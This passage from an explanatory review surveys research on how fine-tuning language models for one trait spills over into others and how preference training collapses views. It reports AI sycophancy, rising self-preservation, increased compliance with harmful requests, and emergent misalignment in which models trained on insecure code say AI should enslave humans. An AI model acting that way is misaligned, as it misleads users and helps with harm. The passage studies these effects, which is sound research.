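- reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote eight answers to each question and training favoured those that an AI judge scored highest for the trait

The three models were Qwen3.5-9B, its base version, and Nvidia's much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. The base version received no instructions, and Nemotron received no examples in the prompt.

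An AI judge scored answers from 0 to 100 on every trait. Hunter and colleagues converted the scores to log-odds, so that a move from 10 to 20 counts for about twice as much as one from 45 to 55. Spillover is then

$$S(A \to B) = \frac{\text{mean log-odds of } B \text{ after inducing } A \;-\; \text{mean log-odds of } B \text{ before}}{\sigma_B}$$

where σ_B is the standard deviation of the log-odds for trait B across answers. A score of +1 therefore means that B rose by one standard deviation.

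In 237 successful runs, the average effect on the 23 other traits was typically about a quarter of the effect on the target (a median ratio of 0.27), though some individual effects were large. Stronger effects on the target tended to bring stronger side effects. The table shows results from supervised fine-tuning, averaged over the models in which the training worked.

| Trained trait | Measured trait | Spillover |
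|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | Compliance with harmful requests | +0.84 |
| Cooperation | Punitiveness | +0.62 |
| Cooperation | Caring about the user | −0.52 |
| Claiming sentience | Self-preservation | +1.10 |
| Rule-based ethics | Self-preservation | +0.57 |
| Certainty | Agreeableness | −2.2 |
| Honesty and humility | Narcissism | −0.59 |
| Narcissism | Honesty and humility | −0.08 |

The results for cooperation are the most surprising. In people, cooperativeness usually goes with kindness, but the models trained for it showed less care for the user and helped more with harmful requests. Compliance rose in all three models, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The size of the effect is less certain. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, and they singled out this result as one of the largest among many. Selecting results this way tends to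 favour overestimates. It is also unclear from the score of +0.84 how many more harmful requests a model would fulfil.

Other evidence shows that inducing a benign value can make a model more or less safe. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, induced 15 values one at a time in eight open models. Empathy, honesty and respect for the law made the models refuse more harmful requests. Creativity made them refuse fewer, and had a worse effect than deception or violence. But these models were both trained on a value and instructed to express it, so the changes in refusals can't be attributed to training alone. The instruction mattered more in models that had already been through post-training. In those models, training alone raised the share of answers expressing the target value only from about 3% to about 4%, while training and instruction together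 raised it to between 22% and 56%.

### Drift

Some side effects occur whichever trait a developer trains. Hunter and colleagues call this drift and estimated it in two ways. They averaged the changes in each trait over all the fine-tuning runs aimed at other traits. They also trained three copies of each model on neutral datasets, built in the same way but meant to bring out nothing in particular. These are the results for Qwen3.5-9B:

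| Measured trait | Average after training other traits | Average after neutral training |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming sentience | +0.72 | +0.15 |
| Compliance with harmful requests | +0.56 | +0.15 |
| Caring about the user | −0.99 | −0.34 |

Much of the apparent effect of cooperation training may therefore have little to do with cooperation. If all three models drifted as Qwen3.5-9B did, the average of +0.56 would account for two thirds of the +0.84. However, that average includes runs that trained spitefulness and other malicious traits, some of which would be expected to increase harmful compliance themselves. Neutral training avoids this problem, and it would account for less than a fifth of the +0.84. But neutral answers may change a model less than answers that display a strong trait, so the true share probably lies between these estimates.

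Drift also predicted spillover surprisingly well. One forecast ignored which trait was trained and used the average change from other runs. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.58 with the results of supervised fine-tuning. Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5, which could read the definitions and test questions, reached about 0.35, and forecasts based on correlations between human personality traits reached 0.32. Only forecasts based on the results of the same training on other models did clearly better than drift, at 0.71.

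In Qwen3.5-9B, the drift was back towards the base model. Across the 24 traits, it correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the base model and the finished one. Hunter and colleagues suggest that almost any fine-tuning may undo part of the character the model gained in post-training. That would be a loss of old values rather than the spread of a new one. It might even restore some of the base model's variety, but neither large study tested this, because both measured average scores and not the range of answers.

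*SafeTune* (2026), which describes a software library for repairing safety after fine-tuning, cites several studies in which harmless training data made open models more willing to comply with harmful requests. The strength of this kind of drift varies. In *Objective Matters* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics problems and measured narcissism and related dark traits. With small and medium amounts of training, most changes were too small to distinguish from chance. With more training, a penalty for moving away from the original model, like the one used in preference optimization, kept drift lower than most other methods.

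Drift could also explain another result from Arora and colleagues. Training for each of the 15 values, from humour to privacy, made the models more empathetic and more inclined to validate the user. Since this happened with every value, the effect probably does not depend on the content of any one of them. But the experiment had no neutral training runs for comparison, and all the models had also received instructions to express the value.

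The measurements also have weaknesses. Hunter and colleagues used scores from a single AI judge. A second AI judge's scores for 1,200 answers correlated closely with the first's (0.92), but the two judges may share blind spots, and humans did only spot checks. Liu and colleagues used AI models to select the training pairs, write the scenarios and score the responses. Scores from AI judges also may not carry over to new situations. The blog post *brief explorations in llm value rankings* reports that rankings of models' values based on AI grading predicted behaviour in ordinary settings only sometimes.

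Hunter and colleagues also tested Qwen3.5-9B with its step-by-step reasoning off, which can greatly affect the results. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained the same model on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. With reasoning off, the model's behaviour on unrelated questions worsened steadily as that share rose. With reasoning on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when 75% of the advice was harmful, and the change became visible only at 90%. If benign traits behave the same way, users who leave reasoning on would see less spillover than Hunter and colleagues measured. Kaplan also found that most of the noise came from variation in the model's answers rather than from the judge, so asking more questions would improve precision more than using a better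 judge would.

### Where the two studies agree and conflict

Both studies found that spillover follows a pattern and that different models share much of it. Hunter and colleagues' tables for supervised fine-tuning had an average correlation of 0.69 between models, which is substantial but lower than in the other study. They used 50 examples per trait instead of thousands, so chance probably obscured more of the pattern. Both studies also found that the pattern depends on the training method.

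The two studies differ on the size of the side effects. In Liu and colleagues' results for Qwen, the average effect on other values was more than half the effect on the target (0.18 against 0.33). That ratio is about twice the one Hunter and colleagues found. The scales aren't comparable, and the choice of values and questions may explain much of the gap. Liu and colleagues' 66 values come from one document and overlap considerably, whereas Hunter and colleagues screened out or rewrote questions that bore on several unintended traits. The amount of spillover a study finds therefore depends partly on how finely its designers divide up values.

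Findings also appear to conflict on how useful written descriptions are. Liu and colleagues found that definitions predicted almost nothing, yet Claude Opus 5.5 made moderately accurate forecasts after reading definitions, test questions and scoring rules. The low figure of 0.05 may therefore be due more to a crude way of comparing sentences than to a lack of information in the text.

Liu and colleagues included no neutral training runs, so drift could explain part of their results, including some of the similarity between models. It probably doesn't explain most of the results. If each value rose or fell by a fixed amount whatever the training, how much training honesty changed tact would be unrelated to how much training tact changed honesty. The ceiling of 0.89 implies that the two directions agreed moderately well. Hunter and colleagues found much less symmetry after supervised fine-tuning,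 where the correlation between the two directions was only 0.18. After reinforcement learning, it was 0.56. Liu and colleagues' preference training also produced slightly more symmetrical results than their supervised fine-tuning.

How one trait spreads across subjects seems easier to predict than how training one trait affects others. Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether the linear relationship between a trait's strength in trained and untrained subjects would hold for a model left out of the fit. The fitted lines typically explained 94% of the variation in sycophancy and 67% of the variation in unsafe advice. It is much harder to predict whether training a model to be sycophantic also makes it more punitive.

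### One trait, two training methods

Hunter and colleagues' results partly support the hypothesis that training selects a character. In a statistical analysis of 19 of the traits, three groups accounted for about half of the variation and appeared in all three models. One group combined power-seeking, grandiosity and sycophancy, another contrasted care and agreeableness with punitiveness and spite, and the third combined honesty, cooperation and rule-based ethics. Instructing a model to show a trait also had side effects similar to those of fine-tuning it on examples of that trait (correlation 0.58), as we would expect if both brought out the same character.

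The results from reinforcement learning are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Its side effects had a correlation of only 0.42 with those of supervised fine-tuning for the same traits. If cooperation training simply selected a cooperative character, that character's other traits should have been much the same under either method. Hunter and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is broadly right about the direction of change but far from a complete account.

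A defender could reply that supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning provide different evidence about the character. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitated answers written mostly by Claude Sonnet 4.6, and those answers carried Claude's tone and habits along with the intended trait. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own answers and the judge rewarded the trait. A writer's habits can pass to a model trained on its answers. In an earlier experiment, the same team trained Llama-3.1-8B on answers from three other models without asking for any particular trait. Llama moved strongly towards the traits of two of those models, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.71, but the correlation for the third was 0.38, which was no better than chance.

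Fine-tuning a model on the answers that reinforcement learning had favoured could test this defence. If the side effects then matched those of reinforcement learning, the different answers would explain the discrepancy. If they still resembled those of ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the training method would matter too, and the hypothesis would need to include it. Even if the defence succeeds, the hypothesis is less useful in practice, because a developer would need to know everything the training answers reveal about their writer, not just which value they were meant to teach. A single AI model that writes training answers for many developers could then pass on traits that none of them chose.

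## Spread to distant subjects, and cases where values hardly move

Honesty and tact are closely related, so it isn't very surprising when training one affects the other. Some experiments have found effects on subjects that seem unrelated to the training data. Others have found that ordinary training data hardly changes a model's views on contested questions.

### Facts and political opinions

Earlier research had found that language models move left during post-training, but post-training data usually rewards helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness together, so it was hard to tell which was responsible. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested truthfulness alone in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* by training reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. These models tended to score left-leaning political opinions above right-leaning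 ones.

The team used four datasets: science questions (SciQ), claims about entities in Wikipedia (FEVER), questions designed to elicit falsehoods (TruthfulQA), and about 4,000 obvious facts and falsehoods written by GPT-4 and Gemini. Each training pair contained a true statement and a false one. The team removed political content, which a keyword search followed by manual labelling found in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other datasets. They then trained Pythia base models of three sizes, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on each dataset, and ran each of the 12 combinations five times.

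The test of political leaning used 13,855 pairs of opposed statements written by GPT-3.5, matched by topic and kept as similar as possible in style and length. In one pair, the left-leaning statement is that investment in clean energy will create jobs, and the right-leaning one is that subsidies for clean energy distort the market and waste taxpayers' money. The left-leaning statements had the higher average score in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, and larger models usually leaned further left. The 12 results aren't independent, because all the models came from one family and each dataset was used with three of them.

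The lean was small on most topics. Fulay and colleagues used a regression to estimate the average difference in score between the two sides on each topic. The table shows some of these differences and what they would mean under the Bradley-Terry formula.

| Topic | Right-leaning score minus left-leaning score | Chance of preferring the left-leaning statement |
|---|---|---|
| Labour unions | −0.23 | 56% |
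| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.12 | 53% |
| Immigration | −0.10 | 53% |
| Climate change | −0.07 | 52% |
| Taxation | +0.03 | 49% |
| Death penalty | +0.15 | 46% |

Preference optimization could widen these differences if the pull towards the base model were weak. Three open reward models trained on ordinary human preferences leaned left much more strongly on some topics than on others. On climate change, they scored left-leaning statements about 1.4 points higher on average than right-leaning ones, which corresponds to an 80% chance of preferring the left-leaning statement. However, models this different may not score on the same scale.

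The gap was largest on labour unions, a subject on which science questions offer little guidance, and close to average on climate change. This counts against one possible explanation, that the truth-trained models had learned to recognize scientific consensus, which in the United States is now closer to the left on some issues. If they had, the gap on climate change should have been unusually large.

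Wording could also explain the left lean. If false statements in the training data contained more words such as "not", and right-leaning statements did too, a reward model could penalize both for those words alone. Fulay and colleagues tested this with a simple statistical model that uses only runs of up to three words. On the facts written by AI, it leaned much as the neural networks did, so wording may well explain those three results. On the other three datasets, its leanings had no clear relation to theirs. Of the nine remaining combinations of model and dataset, at least eight leaned left for some other reason.

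An article in Communications of the ACM suggests two explanations for the result. Even carefully curated facts may be slanted, or the models may already associate truth with certain political views, and training on facts reveals that association. The second explanation fits Christian and colleagues' evidence that reward models inherit values from their base models. A comment quoted by MIT News similarly attributes the result to entangled representations, meaning that a network doesn't store concepts separately.

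The test statements could also be flawed. A small Google model rated the left-leaning statements 81% likely to be liberal on average, but the right-leaning ones only 65% likely to be conservative, so the two sets are not symmetrical. If GPT-3.5 wrote the left-leaning statements in a style closer to factual prose, a model trained on facts would favour them whatever their politics, and a check based on three-word sequences could miss this difference in style.

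A reward model trained to prefer falsehoods would help separate these explanations. If it leaned right, the left lean would be linked to truth itself. If it still leaned left, the lean would have to come from the base model or the test statements. The experiment shows that training on facts does not guarantee politically neutral scores, but without this control it doesn't establish that rewarding truth caused the lean.

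No later study appears to have repeated the experiment with reward models and factual data. The closest is *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026), which fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on answers to 200 economics questions. The answers, written in dry academic prose, either favoured free markets and fiscal conservatism or took the opposite side. The models moved in the matching political direction on criminal justice, the environment and even food and holidays, but barely moved on control questions such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing. When asked open questions, such as what it thought of a particular social group, the right-leaning model gave extreme answers 28% of the time, while the original model never did. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on fifty examples of workplace advice, written in the style of a human-resources consultant, moved it left by 90%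 as much as the left-leaning economics answers did.

This is stronger evidence of spread, because opposite data produced opposite shifts. It is also easier to explain than the result for factual data, because the economics answers had a political slant the model could learn. Part of the effect was shallow, since models trained on right-leaning answers also preferred to turn right at a fork in the road and to stir clockwise. Even the balanced economics answers moved GPT-4.1 to the right, so either they weren't quite balanced or some of the shift was the kind of drift Hunter and colleagues measured. When Graham and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of general assistant data, the left-leaning model kept about half its shift, while the right-leaning one remained significantly shifted in only 2 of 10 categories.

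Other work gives reasons for caution about political measurements. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) reports that fine-tuning changed models' scores on a popular political questionnaire, but that the political content of the data made no difference. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six chat models leaned left by default and moved right when the person asking appeared to be a conservative Republican. Some of the shift after fine-tuning could therefore come from a change in who the model infers is asking.

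### Warmth, helpfulness and insecure code

Training a model to change its manner can also change its accuracy. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took real chatbot conversations and rewrote the chatbots' answers to be warmer while trying to keep the content the same. The dataset had 1,617 conversations with 3,667 pairs of messages, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). The researchers fine-tuned five models on this dataset, from Llama-8B to GPT-4o, and tested them on questions with checkable answers.

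| Test | Rise in error rate, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| General trivia | 4.9 |

The warm models' error rates were on average 7.4 percentage points higher than those of the original models, which ranged from 4% to 35%. The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and was 11 points when the user stated a false belief.

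Ibrahim and colleagues included a control that many studies of spillover lack. They rewrote the same conversations in a cold, direct style and trained three of the models on them. The change in those models' errors ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so fine-tuning alone didn't cause the warm models' extra errors. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from one drop in the smallest model, and refused harmful requests about as often, so they hadn't generally become less capable or less safe. But the warm style deliberately included validating language, which is already close to agreeing with people, so the sycophancy is a fairly near form of spread. The errors on plain medical questions are a more distant one.

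Helpfulness training can also weaken a value that the training examples don't cover. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B further trained on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals. They fine-tuned one copy on 5,000 examples of general assistance and another on 5,000 coding examples, then had an AI judge score answers to 30 questions involving animal welfare. The starting model scored 60.2%, the coding model 65.2% and the helpfulness model 35.7%. The drop also appeared in other languages, although all the fine-tuning data was in English.

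However, coding was harmless only under supervised fine-tuning. With reinforcement learning on 1,500 prompts, the coding model's score fell to 30.3% and the helpfulness model's to 15.4%. The two runs also used different reward models, so the difference in scores may not be due to the subject.

The helpfulness data may have been the problem, since the dataset used, Dolly, has known errors and poorly written answers. The model trained on it scored 22% on the test's control questions, compared with 56% for the starting model and 78% for the coding model. This suggests a general decline as well as a loss of compassion. When asked how to manage wild horses on a farm, the Dolly model gave a brief answer about culling, fencing, permits and costs. The coding model also listed culling, but its longer answer added ethical concerns, fertility control and rehoming. A model that has learned to be brief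 has less room to raise an animal's interests, whether or not its values have changed.

Seawell and colleagues also report that helpfulness training harmed moral reasoning in general. This finding is much less secure than the one about animals, because two runs on the same 67 English questions gave very different results. The gap between the two fine-tuned models was 25.5 points in one run and 2.8 in the other, and the smaller gap isn't statistically significant. The first run averaged five attempts per question and the second three, but that is unlikely to explain the discrepancy.

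The best-known case of distant spread is emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws, with no comment or explanation. On a set of questions unrelated to code, the resulting model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, for example saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Training on secure code had no similar effect.

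Betley and colleagues got a similar result from data that contained no code. They instructed a model to be evil and had it continue sequences of numbers, then trained GPT-4o on the sequences without the instruction. The sequences often included numbers such as 666 and 911. GPT-4o trained on numbers from an ordinary assistant showed almost no effect. The effect was strongest when the test questions resembled the training format, and the insecure-code model likewise misbehaved more when it had to answer in a code-like format. Both results agree with Li and colleagues' finding that harm fades with distance from the training data.

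The 20% figure comes from eight questions chosen to bring out the problem, so it doesn't estimate how often such a model would misbehave in everyday use. The training data was also more consistent than feedback from most pools of human raters would be, since every example encouraged the same behaviour.

### Stances that preference data barely moves

Ordinary post-training data is much more mixed. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed models through both usual stages of post-training to see when their views on contested issues changed. They turned 8,100 prompts written by people from 75 countries into questions, sorted them into 11 topics, such as abortion and immigration, and sampled 50 from each topic, 550 in all.

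At regular intervals during training, a model answered each question five times. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral about the topic, and Bhatia and colleagues averaged these estimates over all the answers on that topic. They described the changes with two measures:

$$M_s = v_s(\text{end}) - v_s(\text{start}), \qquad \eta_s = \frac{\text{steps until } v_s \text{ nears its extreme}}{\text{all steps in the stage}}$$

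Here s is a stance and v_s is its average probability. The drift magnitude, M_s, is how much that probability changed over a stage of training. The drift time, η_s, is the fraction of the stage it took for the probability to come statistically close to the highest or lowest value it would reach. If support for immigration rose from 0.30 to 0.50 and reached 0.50 a tenth of the way through the stage, M would be 0.20 and η would be 0.1.

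Supervised fine-tuning changed stances early, and the direction depended on the dataset. Bhatia and colleagues trained four Llama and Qwen base models on either WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers. On immigration, WildChat raised the smallest Llama's probability of giving a neutral answer by 0.38, and did so early (drift time 0.09). Alpaca raised that probability by only 0.01, but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. The difference reflects the data, since 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. Both datasets were compiled mainly to teach models to follow instructions, so these stances were a by-product.

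The next step was preference optimization on two popular datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, with three methods. PPO is reinforcement learning with a reward model. DPO, from Rafailov and colleagues, is a direct method, and SimPO is a simpler direct method that drops DPO's comparison with the earlier model. The table shows how support changed after training on UltraFeedback.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
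|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

Bhatia and colleagues call the drift minimal, but it would be more accurate to say that it is usually smaller than the effect of supervised fine-tuning. "Minimal" fits much of the table. It doesn't fit a rise of 0.27, and SimPO's effect on immigration is a little larger than Alpaca's.

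Their explanation is that the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets express nearly the same values and differ mostly in length, tone and style. To test it, they built preference data in which the paired answers express very different values. For 9,453 prompts from the same two datasets, another model wrote one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. The researchers then trained some models to prefer the supporting answers and others to prefer the opposing ones.

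With this data, DPO raised the smallest Llama's support for immigration by 0.53 when support was the preferred side. When opposition was preferred, it moved the model only partway, because the model had rarely expressed opposition before. The formula for preference optimization suggests why. If the reward multiplies the odds of a stance by 10, a stance that starts at 50% rises to 91%, but one that starts at 5% rises only to 34%. SimPO raised support by 0.15. PPO changed it by at most 0.02, even with this data, though it had more effect with a weaker penalty for moving away from the earlier model.

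So preference data can change a model's values when the answers being compared express different values. But the synthetic data covered the same 11 topics as the test, so this part of the study shows only that models learn stances they are directly taught. It doesn't show whether those stances spread to other subjects. The supporting answer was also the preferred one on all 11 topics, so a model might have learned a general habit of agreement instead of 11 separate positions.

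### What carries over between domains

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested transfer more directly in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, though they measured quality and safety instead of values. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B on one kind of task and tested them on another. The shifts were from summarizing Reddit posts to summarizing news, from giving engineering advice to giving cooking advice, and from refusing requests about cybercrime to refusing requests about violence.

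An AI judge compared the models' summaries with ones written by people. The figures for Llama show how often the judge preferred the model's summary.

| Training on Reddit posts | Reddit | News |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 16% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 60% | 36% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 90% | 58% |

DPO added 30 points on Reddit posts and 22 on news, so most of the improvement carried over. Karouzos and colleagues emphasize the final gap of 32 points and conclude that direct methods such as DPO specialize too much in their training domain, but the untrained model already had a gap of 29 points.

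The models gave about equally good advice on cooking and engineering, but they answered cooking questions in an engineer's style. Asked whether the vegetables under a roast turkey serve a purpose, one model explained how they absorb fat and prevent smoke and fires, while the untrained model talked about gravy. An ordinary AI judge didn't mark them down for this. When the researchers told the judge to expect answers suited to cooks, models trained only on engineering typically lost 3 to 4 points. A test of general quality can therefore miss the spread of one domain's standards to another.

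In the safety results, reinforcement learning on cybercrime added little caution even about cybercrime. After training, Llama gave safe answers to only 43.9% of prompts about cybercrime and 39.5% of prompts about violence. The low figure for violence therefore doesn't show that caution fails to transfer. The data may explain why training added so little, because annotators had marked which of two answers was safer, and both could be unsafe.

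Results improved greatly when a stronger model wrote the preferred answers for the new domain. Most of Llama's versions then gave safe answers to more than 95% of prompts about violence, but Llama's repeated summaries varied less in meaning. They scored 0.46 for variety after ordinary fine-tuning on Reddit posts and 0.24 after DPO, but only 0.07 to 0.08 after supervised or direct preference training on the stronger model's answers. About 10% of the resulting summaries followed a single template that began with "The article discusses", nearly the same share as in the stronger model's own writing, compared with 0.2% of human summaries.

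### When values move

Contrast in the data explains much of the apparent conflict between these studies. A preference dataset can teach a value only if the preferred and rejected answers differ on it, and in popular datasets they seldom do. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't need rejected answers, because the examples only have to differ from what the model would otherwise have written, as the warm answers, insecure code and right-leaning economics all did. A model can lose a value with even less contrast. Compassion fell after training on Dolly, although the dataset presumably contained few answers hostile to animals. A developer who checks training data for unwanted values could therefore miss damage to values the data doesn't address.

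Contrast doesn't determine which other values will change. Seawell and colleagues suggest that training interferes with values that share internal representations with the new task, which would explain why coding did less harm than general assistance. They didn't measure this overlap. If researchers infer the overlap from which values changed, the explanation can fit any result, so they have to measure the overlap beforehand, as Liu and colleagues did with activations.

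A trained change in values may not carry over even to a closely related task. Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, trained three models to give low ratings to survey statements about one value, such as security, then asked them to judge real conflicts that people had described on Reddit. Lowering the ratings for achievement or security shifted the judgments of all three models in the expected direction. Lowering the ratings for conformity did not do so in any model, although the models' survey answers had changed. Training on statements about taking action transferred more reliably than training on statements about restraint or deference.

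The training method also matters, but no method consistently spreads values more than the others. Nie and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning shifted moral judgments by an average of 5 to 19 points on their scale, depending on the model, while DPO's effect ranged from −4 to +1. However, supervised fine-tuning used ratings and DPO used pairs of opposed statements, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method. In experiments by Bhatia and colleagues, reinforcement learning hardly moved stances on immigration but halved compassion for animals, even when the subject was coding. The strength of the penalty for diverging from the earlier model may matter more than which method is used.

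The order of training also affects what a model retains. When Karouzos and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on news and then on Reddit posts, the judge preferred its news summaries 56% of the time. In the reverse order, the figure was 35%, even though the model had trained on news more recently. Later training can also change a model's values after supervised fine-tuning, though the results of Bhatia and colleagues might suggest otherwise. OLMo gave safe answers to 96% of prompts about violence after supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers. A round of DPO with the same stronger model's answers as the preferred ones cut that to 63%, whereas two other preference methods kept it above 95%.

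## How a slight majority becomes a single default view

Judges often disagree when the answers they compare express different values. If 55 of every 100 judges prefer one view and 45 prefer another, standard training can produce a model that gives the majority's view almost every time, rather than one that expresses the two views in roughly that proportion.

### From 55% to 98%

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and 55% of judges prefer A. The best fit under the Bradley-Terry formula scores A higher than B by ln(55/45), or about 0.20. Preference optimization then multiplies the base model's odds of A over B by e^(0.20β), which equals (55/45)^β. The table shows how often the trained model gives answer A.

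| β | Base model gives A 50% of the time | Base model gives A 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 34% |
| 5 | 73% | 54% |
| 10 | 88% | 76% |
| 20 | 98% | 96% |

The model reproduces the judges' split only if β is 1 and the base model starts out even. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically choose settings equivalent to a β between 10 and 100. (The paper's β is the reciprocal of the one used here, so its figures have been converted.) At a β of 10, an 80/20 split among judges becomes 99.9999% to 0.0001%.

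The calculation assumes that the scores match the judges' shares exactly, that A and B are the only possible answers, and that training reaches its theoretical end point. Real training usually stops earlier, which should preserve more of the base model's mixture. But falling short of the ideal doesn't always preserve variety. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses tasks in which every answer is either valid or invalid, so ideal training would keep the base model's variety among the valid answers. A network that can't represent this mixture may settle on repeating a single valid answer, especially if the penalty is weak.

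Amplifying the majority is sometimes useful. If 55% of judges pick the correct answer to a sum, a model that reproduced their split would be wrong 45% of the time. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in a widely used dataset, and that researchers attribute much of this disagreement to random error. But amplification removes genuine disagreement along with the errors.

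### Two groups, one score

Suppose the judges come from two equal groups with opposed values. One group values A three points more than B, so it chooses A 95% of the time. The other values B three points more, so it chooses A 5% of the time. Together they choose A half the time. The reward model is trained on these choices without data on who made them, so it gives A and B equal scores, as it would if every judge had flipped a coin.

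Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this missing information hidden context. It includes anything that affects the judges' choices but isn't given to the reward model, such as a judge's identity or instructions. They also show that comparisons may not show how much people care. Suppose answer B makes half the population three points better off than answer A does, and the other half one point worse off, so B is one point better on average. In another population, B makes half the people one point better off and the other half three points worse off, so it is one point worse on average. If everyone picks the answer they prefer, both populations split 50/50. No method that uses only these choices can rank the answers correctly for both populations.

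In another of their examples, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would slightly prefer not to read about a grant for poorer students, but a minority badly needs that information. Training on everyone's feedback leads the chatbot to mention the grant less, although mentioning it does more good on average.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the scores from standard training still rank answers by their average value if the hidden differences between judges act like random noise that affects every answer equally. Opposed values break this condition. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proves that any method of learning rewards from comparisons can produce scores arbitrarily far from the population's average, even with just two groups. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) argues that a single reward model serves the majority group and ignores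 the minority. Some newer methods explicitly protect minority groups for this reason.

### An unintended election

With three or more answers, the winner may not even be the majority's choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard training ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of beating each answer in the set:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{b} P(a \text{ preferred to } b)$$

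Here n is the number of answers, and an answer's comparison with itself counts as one half.

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak novel. The frank answer lists its faults, the gentle answer hints at them, and the flattering answer only praises. Sixty of 100 judges rank the answers frank, gentle, flattering. Thirty rank them gentle, flattering, frank, and ten rank them flattering, gentle, frank. (The novel is invented, but the numbers come from a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues.)

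| Answer | Beats frank | Beats gentle | Beats flattering | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | – | 60% | 60% | 0.57 |
| Gentle | 40% | – | 90% | 0.60 |
| Flattering | 40% | 10% | – | 0.33 |

Most judges rank the frank answer first, and it beats each of the other two by 60 to 40. The gentle answer still wins the most comparisons overall because it beats the flattering one by such a wide margin. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these percentages puts the gentle answer about 0.15 points above the frank one. At a β of 10, a model that initially gave all three equally often would be gentle 81% of the time and frank 19%. Optimization would thus make the gentle answer more common, even though most judges preferred the frank one.

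This result depends on which answers the judges saw. Without the flattering answer, the frank one would win. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* similarly shows that adding near-copies of an existing answer can change the scores. The theorem also assumes unlimited data in which every pair appears equally often, which real datasets don't provide.

Voting rules also give people reasons to lie. If the 60 supporters of frankness claimed to like the gentle answer least, its Borda count would fall to 0.40 and the frank answer would win with 0.57.

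As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores. In one version, it estimates a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference into a probability much as the sigmoid does. A large σ indicates that judges disagree about an answer, and collecting more data doesn't shrink it. A second version assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores.

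The team tested both versions of the method on a dataset in which some comparisons rewarded helpfulness and others harmlessness, without giving the reward model information about which was which. In the version with means and standard deviations, the answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data. They explained only 53% when the two were combined, which showed that the method had detected the conflict between the two goals.

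The ten-score version also helped with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful answers. Across 187 pairs of responses, each with one safe and one harmful, a standard reward model scored the harmful response higher in 25% of pairs. The ten-score version did so in 32% when the researchers compared average scores, but in only 13% when they compared nearly worst-case scores (the bottom 1% of each range). Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model. This caution makes sense for safety, but on a contested moral question it would penalize any answer that some group strongly dislikes, so it could favour bland answers instead of restoring a range of views.

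### Preference collapse

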